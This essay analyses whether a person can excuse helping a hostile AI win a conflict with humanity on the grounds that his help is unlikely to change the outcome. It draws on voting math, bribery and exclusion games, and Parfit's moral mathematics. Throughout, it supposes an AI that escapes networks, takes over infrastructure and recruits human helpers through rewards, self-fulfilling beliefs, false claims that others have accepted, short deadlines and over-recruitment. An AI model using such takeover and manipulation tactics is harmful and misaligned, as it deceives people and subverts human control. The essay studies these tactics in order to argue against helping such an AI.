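| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 2,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 400,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 400,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 80,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 40,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1 million | 4,000 | 1 in 5 million | 800 |

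Greater confidence that the AI will win reduces the expected harm only in proportion to the fall in humanity's chance of winning. On Barnett's assumptions, the engineer would have to put that chance below one in four million before the expected harm fell below one person, and on Ord's, below one in 800,000. It is hard to see what evidence could justify such confidence about a conflict with no precedent. The expected harm is large because each of the 10,000 choosers decides, in effect, for 800,000 people.

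A self-interested engineer would still accept the $1 million reward. If he has $10 million of his own at stake and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being pivotal, his expected loss is $50, again counting a tie as half a win. A public-spirited engineer can't say the chance is zero, though he could still ask whether it is small enough to ignore.

Ord's column is the safer of the two here because Barnett's evidence for Narrow Upsets comes from Senate races, and an unexpected human victory over an AI might not be narrow. But both columns depend on the probability not peaking on the losing side of a tie.

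### When outcomes bunch on either side of a tie

Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, accept Barnett's derivation and his claim about narrow upsets. They agree that he has shown the usual pessimism about voting to be too hasty. But they object to Partial Unimodality. They describe several elections in which the favourite is projected to get 52% of the vote but is more likely to get 48% than 50%.

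In one of their cases, 4% of the electorate votes as a guru instructs. He currently backs the favourite, who will get about 52% of the vote if the guru doesn't change his mind and about 48% if he does. A 50% result is therefore very unlikely. A terrorist attack just before polling day could have the same effect by moving a block of voters at once. So could a group that is hard to poll, since pollsters have either allowed for it correctly or missed it entirely. In a fourth case, news that the race is close brings out a minority that usually stays at home.

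Real forecasts sometimes have this shape. Liron and Enoch cite Nate Silver's model of the 2014 US Senate elections, which allowed for the polls being wrong in the same direction everywhere. In the model, the most likely result was 52 Republican seats, but 49 and 50 were each more likely than 51. A commenter on Neyman's post cites *The Economist*, which in late October 2024 gave Trump a 20% chance of winning all seven swing states, the most likely of the 128 possible combinations. The next most likely, at 7%, was Harris winning all seven. The commenter had assumed that an election that could go either way must be close, and later called this a mistake.

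Defectors are more likely than voters to bunch in this way. The AI's promises are worth more if it wins, so each acceptance that becomes known makes the offer more attractive to the next person. If few people accept, the AI looks weak, its promises look worthless, and those who have already accepted have reason to fear punishment. An even split is unstable because a small movement in either direction encourages more people to move the same way. People who choose in secret can't follow one another, but they may still all react to the same event, such as the AI taking over a power grid.

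Mathematicians have used the Curie-Weiss model, which comes from the physics of magnets, to study voters who prefer to agree with one another. According to *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012), the model covers everything from independent voting, when this preference has zero strength, to unanimous voting, when its strength is infinite. *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* places an abrupt transition at a strength of 1. An even split is the likeliest result below that point, while above it the likeliest result is a majority for one side or the other. At a strength of 1.5, that majority is about 93%.

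A bandwagon can make the engineer's pivot probability far lower than either bound. Suppose there is a 99% chance that about 80% of the 10,000 side with the AI and a 1% chance that only about 20% do, with a standard deviation of five percentage points around each figure. Humanity still has a 1% chance of winning, but a tie is six standard deviations from both peaks. Its probability is about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected number of people harmed drops from 40,000 to about 0.05. Barnett's other assumption also fails, because when humanity wins, it usually wins by a wide margin. This calculation holds the other choices fixed, but in a bandwagon the engineer's choice may influence some of them.

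Liron and Enoch report that Barnett suggested in correspondence that the effects they describe are probably small and rare, and tend to cancel out. They don't find this plausible, though they have no data on how often Partial Unimodality fails. The reply is even weaker for defectors, because a bandwagon strengthens whatever movement has already begun.

Barnett also argued that a second peak does not always hurt his case. If the favourite is projected to get 54% and the possible error is four points, the second peak is at 50%, which makes a tie more likely. Liron and Enoch doubt that many elections fit this description. An AI's bandwagon could fit it only if it stalled at about the number of helpers the AI needs, and nothing in the mechanism would make it stop there.

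Ord's remaining reply, which is stronger, is that even if a second peak exists, voters can rarely know where it is. A voter who is unsure has to spread his probability over many possible locations, and this fills in the gap around a tie. Liron and Enoch tentatively answer that uncertainty about the shape of the distribution may differ in kind from ordinary uncertainty about the result. They add that a voter often knows a good deal about the particular election. Ord thinks it very implausible that someone's beliefs before an election would leave almost no probability between two peaks.

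How much this helps the engineer depends on how precisely he can predict the two outcomes. If the standard deviation around each peak is ten percentage points instead of five, the chance of a tie rises from 1 in 80 billion to about 1 in 226,000, and the expected number harmed rises from 0.05 to about 18,000. To use the bandwagon as an excuse, he would need to know before anyone had chosen, to within a few percentage points, how many people would accept in each case.

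## How many helpers the stronger side needs and what it would pay for one

An AI trying to get a password or a shipment of chips does not need help from a majority of the people who could supply it. One guard may be enough to let it out of a closed network, while taking over a power grid might require dozens of operators. A person's chance of being pivotal depends heavily on how many helpers the AI needs.

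### Pivot probabilities for different thresholds

Suppose 200 people are able to help, and each of the other 199 independently does so with chance *q*. If the threshold is *k* helpers, a person is pivotal when exactly *k* − 1 of the others help. Writing C(199, *k* − 1) for the number of ways to choose those *k* − 1 people,

pivot probability = C(199, *k* − 1) × *q*ᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − *q*)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

The table gives the results for three thresholds. A dash means less than 1 in a trillion.

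| Chance that each other person helps | AI needs 1 helper | AI needs 20 | AI needs all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | – | – |
| 1% | 13.5% | – | – |
| 5% | 0.004% | 0.3% | – |
| 10% | 1 in 1.3 billion | 9.4% | – |
| 20% | – | 0.003% | – |
| 99% | – | – | 13.5% |
| 99.9% | – | – | 82% |

If one helper is enough, a person is pivotal only when nobody else helps, and the formula becomes (1 − *q*)¹⁹⁹. At a *q* of 1%, the AI has an 86.5% chance of winning without him. He can truthfully say that it will probably win anyway, but his refusal still has a 13.5% chance of stopping it. At 5%, he should expect about ten other helpers, and his chance of being pivotal falls to 1 in 27,000. A self-interested person could ignore so small a chance, but if the AI's victory would harm all eight billion people alive, his help would still harm an expected 295,000 of them.

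If the AI needs 20 helpers, one person's help adds the most to its chance of winning when *q* is about 10%, because about 20 of the others are then likely to help. His help raises that chance from a little over half to about 62%. When *q* is 5%, the AI will probably fall well short of 20, and the probability that his help decides the outcome is only 0.3%. But the AI's chance of winning without him is about 0.25%, so his help more than doubles it.

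An AI might need all 200 people if each held one part of a secret key, because any refusal would then block it. If it won, every helper would have been pivotal, and none could say that it would have won without him. But beforehand, a person who thought someone else was sure to refuse could still expect his own help to do no harm.

Often nobody knows the threshold. If a person thinks every threshold from 1 to 200 is equally likely, his pivot probability is exactly 1 in 200 whatever *q* is, because however many others help, one of the 200 possible thresholds makes his help decisive. If he is 90% sure that the AI needs nobody and spreads the other 10% evenly over the thresholds, the probability is 1 in 2,000, which corresponds to an expected four million people harmed.

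Uncertainty about *q* also matters. Someone who thinks *q* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5% might use the average, 2.55%, and calculate that he has a 0.6% chance of being pivotal when one helper is enough. The correct answer is 41%, because *q* has a 50% chance of being low, and if it is, he is very likely to be the only helper.

Some help has no threshold. Each extra server might make the AI a little faster, or let it run a few more copies of itself. If its chance of winning rose steadily from 40% with no helpers to 60% with all 200, each helper would add 0.1 percentage points. Nobody would be pivotal, but each person's marginal contribution would be the same however many others helped, so the claim that the others had already done enough would be false. (Real helpers would seldom contribute equal amounts.)

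### How belief in the excuse can make it true

The value of *q* depends on what 200 people decide, and each of them is trying to guess what the others will do. Consider self-interested people who face the case where one helper is enough. The AI pays each helper a reward *r* in advance, and everyone loses *L* if it wins. A person who helps gets *r* and causes a loss that he would otherwise have escaped only if all the others had refused. Helping therefore pays when

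*r* > *L*(1 − *q*)¹⁹⁹

If the reward is $100,000 and the loss is $10 million, *r* is 1% of *L*. The two sides of the formula are then equal when *q* is about 2.3%, which means a person expects four or five of the others to help.

This is a tipping point. If everyone believes that *q* is 2%, each person has a 1.8% chance of being pivotal and an expected loss of $180,000, so everyone refuses and the true *q* drops to zero. If everyone believes that *q* is 3%, the chance falls to 0.23% and the expected loss to $23,000, so everyone accepts and the true *q* rises to 100%.

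"All refuse" and "all help" are both stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. When all refuse, a single helper would gain $100,000 but lose $10 million. When all help, a single refuser would give up $100,000 and the AI would still win. The excuse is then true for each of them, but only because they all acted on it. Each ends up $9.9 million worse off than if they had all refused.

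The size of the reward has little effect on the tipping point. A reward of $1 million, like the engineer's, lowers it to about 1.15%, and one of $10,000 raises it to about 3.4%. An AI may therefore recruit people like this more easily by changing their beliefs about one another than by paying them more. It could persuade someone considering the $1 million by convincing him that three of the other 199 will accept.

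A public-spirited chooser who counts the same $10 million loss for each of eight billion people should still accept the $100,000 once *q* exceeds about 13%. But he would need to be extremely sure of that figure, because a one-in-a-million chance that *q* is really 1% would be enough to make him refuse.

If the AI needs 20 helpers, the $100,000 reward makes it worth helping when almost nobody else does, because one more helper would still leave the AI with too few. So *q* rises to about 5.7%, where each person's pivot probability reaches 1% and any further increase would make helping too risky. The AI then wins only about 1% of the time. But if people come to believe that *q* is above about 14.6%, each expects that the AI probably has enough helpers without them, and all 200 accept.

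In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal, whose voting game appeared earlier, found that when a project succeeds only if enough people contribute, it is stable for exactly the necessary number to do so. Here the project is defeating the AI, and people contribute by refusing to help it. If 181 people refuse, the other 19 can take the money without letting the AI win. If any of the 181 joined them, he would be the twentieth helper, and the AI would win. But unless people can see one another's decisions, no one knows whether he would be the nineteenth helper or the twentieth.

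If the AI needs all 200, the outcome in which everyone helps is no longer stable. Anyone who expected the other 199 to accept would know that refusing was worth $10 million to him, so he would turn down $100,000. To be sure of winning with ordinary payments, the AI would have to pay each of them more than he stood to lose.

### Buying a committee for almost nothing

The engineer's excuse is that his help changes nothing. With $10 million at stake and a one-in-a-million effect, he expects to lose only $10 by helping, yet the AI has offered him $1 million. An offer that large may make him doubt the excuse.

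A buyer can badly want a group's help even though no single member's help matters. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007) showed that an outsider can control a committee's decision at no cost if he can pay a different amount for a vote that turns out to be decisive. An earlier draft (Dal Bó 2004) explains how with an example. Three neighbours jointly own a green area, and a developer wants to buy it for a very low price and cover it with houses. She needs two yes votes, and all three neighbours oppose the sale.

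Suppose each neighbour would lose $10,000. The developer promises each of them a penny for a yes vote, plus $10,000 if that vote turns out to be decisive. Each neighbour then faces these results:

| Other neighbours voting yes | Result for him if he votes yes | Result for him if he votes no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gains 1 cent | Nothing |
| 1 | Gains 1 cent, as the bribe covers his loss | Nothing |
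| 2 | Loses $9,999.99 | Loses $10,000 |

Each neighbour ends up one cent better off by voting yes, whatever the others do, so all three vote yes. With three yes votes, no single vote is decisive, so the developer can keep her promises by paying three cents in total. She gets the land, and the neighbours lose $30,000 between them. They would lose just as much if the project were worth only $100 to her.

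Each neighbour can correctly say afterwards that his own vote changed nothing, because the developer designed the offer to produce that result. An AI could make the same kind of offer to the committee of five and get the servers while owing almost nothing. It would promise each member a trivial sum, plus full protection from the consequences if his was the deciding vote.

The scheme works only if the developer can see how each neighbour voted and the neighbours believe she would pay the $10,000. It fails if the decision must be unanimous, because every yes vote is then decisive and she has to cover all three neighbours' full losses. It also fails if she can only make ordinary offers. Under a secret ballot, for instance, she could pay people if the sale went through but not for how they voted. To be confident of winning, she would then have to cover two neighbours' losses, about $20,000 in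 total.

Scruples raise the price as well. If voting yes would trouble each neighbour as much as losing $1,000, even when his vote made no difference, the cheapest method costs the developer $3,000. If it would trouble him as much as losing $50,000, she pays $120,000. When scruples are weak, she pays only for them, because the pivotal bribes offset the neighbours' stake in the outcome. Loyalty therefore protects a committee from this scheme better than its members' fear of the result does.

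Talking does not help the neighbours, because each is still better off voting yes whatever he has told the others. A binding contract would help, such as one that made yes voters compensate no voters. So would a rule that let any one member switch the committee to unanimous voting before the main decision. But Dal Bó warns that when members want different things, such a rule would give everyone a veto and could paralyse the committee.

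Dal Bó suggests the result may help explain why political favours seem so cheap. In American data he cites, the benefits to certain interest groups were around 10,000 times what they spent. This is only indirect support, since those groups may have got some of the benefits for other reasons.

Cryptocurrency designers worry about a similar scheme. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin 2015) describes an attack devised by Andrew Miller on SchellingCoin, a system in which users vote on whether a statement is true and everyone in the majority gets a reward. If the reward is $10, an attacker promises $10.01 to everyone who votes for the false answer, payable only if that answer loses. If it does lose, a user who voted for it gets $10.01 from the attacker, while one who voted honestly gets $10 from the system. If it wins, a user who voted for it gets $10 from the system, and one who voted honestly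 gets nothing. Everyone is therefore better off voting for the false answer, even users who are sure it will lose, so it wins and the attacker pays nothing.

Buterin notes that Bitcoin's method of confirming transactions has the same weakness but has survived. He thinks users may be altruistic enough to leave attackers unsure of success. The engineer also has more reason to resist than these users, who lose nothing when the attack succeeds.

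An AI would find it hard to make either promise believable. The developer owes the large payment only if she wins by one vote, and no court could make a victorious AI pay. The cryptocurrency attacker owes his payment only if he loses, and a defeated AI could pay only from money it had put out of its own reach beforehand, which the authorities might seize first.

### Offers that work because others are expected to accept

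An AI may not need such elaborate promises. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, explain how a monopolist could keep out a competitor by asking customers to sign contracts not to buy from anyone else. If a competitor needs at least 15 of 100 customers to survive, the monopolist has to sign up only 86. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, because no competitor will appear whatever he does.

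In one of their examples, the monopolist needs 90 signatures out of 100. Monopoly prices cost each customer 14 and bring in a profit of 10 per customer, so compensating 90 customers would cost 1,260, more than the total profit of 1,000. The monopolist can still keep the competitor out if each customer believes that at least 90 others will sign, because a payment of 1 is then enough to get his signature, and signing up all 100 costs only 100. If each believes that nobody else will sign, he refuses, because he would be giving up 14 for a payment of 1. Both beliefs are self-fulfilling, as in the tipping-point game.

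The monopolist can do better by approaching customers publicly, one at a time. Suppose it has already paid 14 each to 70 of them. It needs 20 more, at a cost of 280, and the remaining 30 would bring in a profit of 300, so everyone can see that it would be willing to pay. The next ten customers know that refusing would not stop it, because it could still buy the last 20, so they sign for nothing, and in the end the other 20 do too. Once the first 70 can foresee this, they have no reason to hold out either. On these numbers, the monopolist can avoid paying anyone because customers can see that it would pay if necessary.

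Rasmusen and colleagues add that a customer might take the offer of a contract as a sign that the others will accept, since contracts are useful to the monopolist only if enough customers sign. The monopolist can also set short deadlines to stop customers consulting each other. An AI could use both methods. Its offer would suggest to the engineer that other people are accepting, and a one-hour deadline would prevent him from checking.

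Talking can help here, unlike in Dal Bó's case, because every buyer would rather refuse if he trusted the others to refuse too. Landeo and Spier (2007) tested such contracts in a laboratory experiment, also titled *Naked Exclusion*. When the seller had to offer all buyers the same terms, the seller succeeded when the buyers failed to coordinate on refusing. Letting the buyers talk to each other beforehand made the contracts less effective, even though nothing they said was binding.

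The original argument needed some correction, and in a reply also called *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) thanked the economists Segal and Whinston for improving it. Rasmusen and his coauthors maintained that exclusion could be profitable, but only under limited conditions, and that such contracts would normally cost too much. An AI could not count on people expecting the worst of each other.

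A cautious buyer might therefore want to be sure of success even if the committee members coordinate as well as they can. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) works out the cheapest way to do this with ordinary bribes. In its example, the buyer needs two yes votes from a committee of three. Each member knows his own loss but not the others', which could be anything from zero to, say, $10,000.

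If the buyer bribes only two members, each knows that the proposal can't pass without his vote. To be certain of their votes, she must offer each the full $10,000, or $20,000 in all. If she bribes all three, each knows that the other two might pass the proposal without him, so he will accept less. Just under $3,000 each is then enough, which brings the total down to about $8,900.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff show that the cheapest way to bribe a committee is generally to bribe at least about 50% more members than the buyer needs, or everyone if the committee is too small for that. Newman, in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, argues that it can be cheap to bribe many small operators of a cryptocurrency's computers, because each one barely changes the attack's chance of success and bears little of the damage. An AI that needs 20 helpers might therefore approach 30 or more,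 since each would then find it easier to believe that his help was unnecessary and would ask for less.

### What the offer says about the engineer's importance

A small reward is poor evidence that help is unimportant. The three neighbours got a penny each, but together they gave the developer everything she wanted.

A large reward is better evidence of importance, though it has other possible explanations. The AI may rate the engineer's contribution much higher than he does. If it put his contribution at nine percentage points, $1 million would be little more than his expected loss. It may also expect him to have scruples and be offering money to overcome them. Or it may have to pay somebody to do the job, even if several people could do it equally well.

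An AI that chooses sensibly and means to pay won't spend more on the engineer's reward, *r*, than his help is worth to it. If *V* is the value of victory to the AI, in money, and *m* is its estimate of how much his help raises its chance of victory, then *r* can be at most *mV*, so *m* must be at least *r* ÷ *V*. For example, if victory is worth $100 trillion to the AI and it really gives up $1 million to get his help, it must think he improves its chances by at least 1 in 100 million.

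If everyone alive stands to lose $10 million, a chance that small costs the engineer an expected ten cents, which he can ignore if he cares only about himself. If he cares about everyone, the expected loss is about $800 million, and he could accept a $1 million reward only if the chance were at least 800 times smaller. More generally, if the AI's victory would harm the world more than it would benefit the AI, the expected harm from a public-spirited engineer's help exceeds any reward worth paying for the AI. He should therefore turn the reward down, provided the AI's estimate of *m* is right.

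This reasoning fails when the AI gives up much less to provide the reward than the reward is worth to the engineer. The AI might give up almost nothing by sparing his family after a victory, even if he values that at $9 million, and it gives up nothing by making a false promise. A promise of vast wealth later is therefore weaker evidence of his importance than a smaller sum paid in advance, especially if the AI is short of money during the conflict.

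He can also learn something from how the AI makes its offer. If it sends the same message to 10,000 employees, it wants some of them to accept but may not care whether he does. A message that names his group of servers and the shutdown procedure suggests that the AI looked for someone in his position. But if the AI also tells him that most of his colleagues have already agreed, he should give that claim little weight, because the AI would have reason to make it even if it were false.

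## Whether a tiny or surplus contribution still counts against helping

Suppose the engineer has studied the offer, estimated roughly how many other people the AI has recruited, and still concludes that his help won't decide who wins. He then needs his second premise, that there is no reason against an act that doesn't change the outcome. This premise appeals most to consequentialists, who judge acts only by their consequences. *Indeterminacy and impotence* (Hale 2022) treats two arguments for the excuse separately, that one person's part is too small and that the outcome is already settled, because each needs its own reply.

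### The bean bandits

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) tested the argument from small parts with a story about 100 bandits, which Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells. The bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each takes one villager's meal. A week later they return with moral qualms, but notice that each lunch consists of 100 beans and that nobody can taste the difference one bean makes. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. They leave "pleased to have done no harm", and the villagers go as hungry as they did the week before.

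Glover drew a "principle of divisibility" from this. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a page of notes for an ethics course, he counted an imperceptible contribution as a fraction of the harm it helps cause, rather than as zero. Each bandit takes 100 of the 10,000 beans, or one lunch, the same amount he took on the first raid.

People who help an AI could be in the bandits' position. Suppose that 1,000 technicians each divert a thousandth of a city's water to cool the AI's computers. None of the 100,000 residents would notice if one technician stopped, but together the technicians leave the city without water. By Glover's principle, each has done as much harm as someone who cut off all the water to 100 people.

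Glover treated sharp thresholds differently. Once a candidate has a majority, further votes for her add nothing, and he accepted that an act that makes no difference is not wrong. But he warned of a "size illusion". A donor who realizes that his gift won't make a significant difference to a famine may conclude that it won't make one to anyone, although it could save a life. Similarly, a technician who can't stop an AI from winning might still give one family time to escape by delaying a repair.

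### Parfit on shares and imperceptible harms

Derek Parfit's *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (1984), a chapter of his book *Reasons and Persons*, develops Glover's idea. The mistakes are crediting each person with a share of what a group achieves, looking only at the effects of single acts, and ignoring very small chances, very small effects, and effects too small to perceive.

Parfit uses an example to show what is wrong with crediting each helper with an equal share of the result. A flood has trapped 100 miners, and four people can save them all by standing on a platform to raise a lift. Four people are ready to do this. You could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If each of five rescuers gets credit for a fifth of the result, joining counts as saving 20 lives and looks better than saving ten. But the four would have saved the miners without you, so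 joining them saves no one else and leaves the ten to die.

In a second case, rescuing the 100 miners takes four people, you are one of the only four available, and you could instead save 50 other people on your own. If you counted only your quarter share of the rescue, you would credit yourself with 25 lives, so you would go and save the 50, and the 100 miners would die. Parfit concludes that you should compare everything that would happen if you acted one way with everything that would happen if you acted another. By that test, if an AI needs four helpers to kill 100 people and has exactly four, each helper's decision to help results in 100 deaths, since all 100 people would live if he refused.

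Parfit addresses imperceptible effects with a case of 1,000 torturers and 1,000 victims. In the "bad old days", each torturer turned a switch 1,000 times on one victim's machine. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together they caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on every machine. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

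A defender of these "harmless torturers" might claim that pain cannot get worse unless the sufferer can notice the change. Parfit tests the corresponding claim about relief with 1,000 thirsty men in a desert. People pour pints of water into a cart, and the water is divided equally among the men, so each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint. Once the cart holds 100 pints, nobody can notice the effect of one more. If only noticeable relief counts, the men are as thirsty with 101 pints as with 100, and so on up to 1,000. This leads to the absurd conclusion that a full pint would relieve a man's thirst no more than a tenth of a pint.

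Parfit concludes that pain can become slightly better or worse without anyone noticing, because a person can mind it slightly more or less than he realises. Anyone who rejects this has to deny that "at least as bad as" carries over from one step to the next, and must then accept that many acts can together make someone's pain much worse even though no single act makes it worse. On either view, an act can be wrong even if nobody could perceive its effect.

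Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with this conclusion but called Parfit's three main arguments for it highly questionable. She raised the question in connection with the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak.

The two explanations differ over a torturer who works alone. Natural causes have already given each victim about as much pain as 500 turns of the switch would, and the torturer adds one more turn. Parfit thinks the torturer acts wrongly, because it cannot matter whether a person adds to harm caused by other people or by nature. Others disagree, and they would have to say that the torturers in the original case act wrongly because of the group's joint effect. If an AI has only one human helper, and that person adds imperceptibly to the suffering the AI causes, the helper resembles the lone torturer.

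### The expected-value reply

Kagan (2011) describes a related puzzle, in which an act has bad results if enough people do it, yet any one person's doing it seems to make no difference. Kagan, Peter Singer and Alastair Norcross all answer by multiplying a small chance by a large harm. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, quotes all three on whether to eat factory-farmed chicken.

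Norcross supposes that 250 million Americans each eat 25 chickens a year. The industry wouldn't respond if one of them stopped, but it would have to respond to a large enough group. If it breeds 250,000 fewer chickens a year for every 10,000 people who stop, someone who gives up chicken has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing such a group. His expected effect is 250,000 ÷ 10,000, or 25 fewer chickens a year, which is the number he used to eat. The size of the group doesn't change this result, because if the industry responded only once for every million people who stopped, his chance would be 100 times smaller and the effect 100 times larger.

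The same reasoning would apply to an AI that opened another drone factory each time 50 more technicians accepted its offer. If each factory led to 1,000 deaths, a technician who had no idea how many more acceptances the AI needed would have a 1 in 50 chance of triggering a new factory. His acceptance would cause an expected 20 deaths, although 49 times out of 50 it would cause none.

### Slack

Budolfson objects that people often know something about how far away the next threshold is. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest in a stove. If Richard ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. On Norcross's reasoning, buying one shirt has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more to be printed, or one more on average. But a customer who knows Richard's sales figures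 can see that this is wrong. If sales vary around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that the customer's shirt is the 18,001st is about 1 in 80 billion.

Budolfson thinks that meat production has similar slack. Some meat goes out of date and becomes animal feed, which absorbs small changes in demand. Ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mainly by their land, budget and the price of feed, and those who lease government land usually keep as many as their permits allow. He adds that the slack need not be large if people can rely on it.

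An AI could create slack by recruiting more people than it needs. Suppose it needs 20 helpers, and each person who accepts has an independent 95% chance of doing what he promised. If its victory would harm all eight billion people alive, the size of its reserve makes an enormous difference:

| People who accept | Chance that one person's help is decisive | Expected number harmed by his help |
|---|---|---|
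| 20 | 38% | 3 billion |
| 30 | 1 in 1.4 million | 5,900 |
| 40 | 1 in 4 quadrillion | 0.000002 |

With 40 recruits, the expected-value argument against helping has almost disappeared. Budolfson mentions a disturbing consequence of this kind of result: factory farmers could make buying their meat harmless by deliberately breeding and wasting more animals. Consequentialists would then have less reason to avoid their products because the farmers had behaved worse. Likewise, an AI that corrupted 20 more people than it needed would remove this reason against helping for all 40.

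However, the last row depends on the recruits acting independently, and the police might find the plan and arrest many of them at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disruption after which any number of the other 39, from none to all, is equally likely to follow through. Then there is a 1 in 4,000 chance that exactly 19 of them do, and each person's help harms an expected two million people. So a helper who relies on slack needs to know how much there is and that it would survive a disruption.

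Consequentialists can also reply that slack only moves a threshold, and that enough people will eventually cross it. This reply has little force for someone like Richard's customer, who knows that he is nowhere near the threshold. A better reply considers everyone who would refuse if morality required it. If they are too few to use up the slack, they could not stop the harm even together, so we shouldn't expect one of them to stop it alone. If there are enough of them, nobody can be confident that some slack will remain without assuming that most of them will ignore their duty. For example, an AI with 40 recruits would fail if 21 of them refused. A recruit who seriously asks whether he should refuse has some evidence that others are asking too.

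Hale thinks Budolfson's cases are about unpredictability. Putting marbles in a jar brings it closer to overflowing, but buying marbles might leave toy shops with more or fewer, depending on how manufacturers and other customers react. Similarly, the engineer's refusal might alert the authorities or provoke the AI into attacking sooner. That uncertainty gives him no more reason to think his help harmless than disastrous. Unless he has grounds to expect refusal to backfire, the servers he would leave running still count against helping.

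### Harms with no sharp threshold

Norcross and Budolfson both assume that some number of people makes the difference. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh 2023) summarises Julia Nefsky's argument that there isn't always such a number. She enlarges Parfit's desert case to 10,000 men and 10,000 pints, so that each pint gives each man one extra drop. She argues that one drop cannot turn a worse state of thirst into a better one, because the boundary between the states is too vague. If so, a person who adds a pint has no chance of crossing a threshold, and the expected benefit from crossing one is zero.

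Kagan and others reply that if no single drop ever helped, then 10,000 drops wouldn't either. This is the paradox of the heap, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Nefsky answers that the paradox is an unsolved problem for everybody, so her critics can't use it to refute her. Venkatesh leaves the dispute open, but notes that her view may lead to other paradoxes. Nefsky's second objection is that even if a threshold exists, crossing it may change very little, such as from extreme thirst to slightly less extreme thirst.

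Her argument applies better to how much people suffer than to who wins. It might help defend a technician who makes life under a victorious AI imperceptibly harsher for everyone, but it does little to defend the engineer, whose help changes the probability of a victory that everyone would notice. Parfit disagreed with the view that an imperceptible benefit is not a benefit, though he found it plausible. He thought nobody could plausibly claim that a very small chance is not a chance.

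### When the outcome is certain

The excuse is hardest to answer when one person's help has no chance of changing the outcome. In one of Parfit's cases, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither shot changes whether he dies. If only the effects of single acts mattered, neither would have done wrong by causing his death, a conclusion Parfit calls absurd. In *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, he argues that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm.

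That answer must limit who belongs to the group. The man would also have lived if X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with his death. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If an AI would have won without human help, its helpers did not together cause its victory. They may have caused it together if the AI would have lost without any of them, even though no single helper was needed.

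Surplus members make this harder to apply. If all five members of the committee vote to give the AI the servers, any three of them could have stopped it, so there is no single smallest group. In one version of Parfit's desert case, someone who arrives with a pint after the cart is full has no moral reason to pour it in, because that would only make another pint overflow. If the same rule covered harms, it would excuse anyone who joined an AI's helpers knowing that it already had enough, and it is hard to see why X and Y could not use the same defence.

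According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Eggleston argued that Parfit's answer makes mere participation matter morally, which conflicts with his reasons for rejecting shares. In the first mining case, Parfit gave no weight to taking part in a rescue that would succeed anyway. Jackson denied that consequentialists make a mistake by considering only single acts.

Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, a rough and unfinished draft, came round to a similar view. He wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that the effects of single acts are enough, provided we judge people by what they had reason to believe. His verdict on the two gunmen then depends on what each of them knew:

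- If neither knew about the other, each had reason to think he would be killing the man, so each acted wrongly.
- If they had agreed to shoot together, each did wrong by agreeing, since that made the other more likely to shoot.
- If each thought the other would probably shoot, holding back could not have made things worse and might have saved the man, so each should have held back.
- If each was certain that the other would shoot, the expected effects of shooting no longer count against it, although the motive may still deserve blame.

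As long as the engineer has any doubt, his case is like the third version, except that he loses the reward if he refuses. Parfit accepts that such a loss changes the case, because a pointless sacrifice makes the outcome slightly worse. On the earlier figures, a public-spirited engineer should still give up $1 million unless the chance that his refusal matters is below about 1 in 80 billion.

If he really could know that everyone else's choice was fixed and that the AI would win, he could not prevent its victory. A moral theory is not defective for recognising this, and the fault lies with the people who have made refusal useless. It would be more embarrassing for consequentialists if people who all followed their theory brought about the disaster they wanted to avoid. This could happen in the 200-person game described earlier if each person expected the other 199 to accept.

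Parfit considered a choice of this kind, in which two people do best if both choose B, second best if both choose A, and badly if they choose differently. If each knows that the other wants the best result, each should predict that the other will choose B, and so choose B too. Public-spirited people who know that the others are also public-spirited should therefore expect one another to refuse. They would go wrong only if something misled them about one another, such as the AI falsely reporting that most had accepted.

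Outside consequentialism, premise 2 can fail even when the outcome is entirely fixed. Budolfson observes that someone who joins a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the victim would suffer the same injuries without him. Whether helping an AI violates anyone's rights depends on the kind of help. Disabling a guard would violate rights more clearly than leaving a server switched on.

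Some philosophers have looked for a middle position, in which a person can have a reason connected with the outcome even though he doesn't change it. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky proposes that an act can help to bring about an outcome as long as it is not superfluous. An act is not superfluous if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. A committee member who votes yes while the committee's votes are still uncertain could be helping the AI in this sense, even if it turns out to have votes to spare. He could not be helping it in this sense once three others have irrevocably voted yes.

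Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, appeals instead to how secure an outcome is. On this account, a person has a reason to refrain from an act if it brings a harmful outcome closer to happening, even if the harm will occur either way. If all five committee members vote yes, three would have to change their votes to stop the AI. If E votes no and the other four vote yes, only two would have to change. E's yes vote therefore makes the AI's victory more secure.

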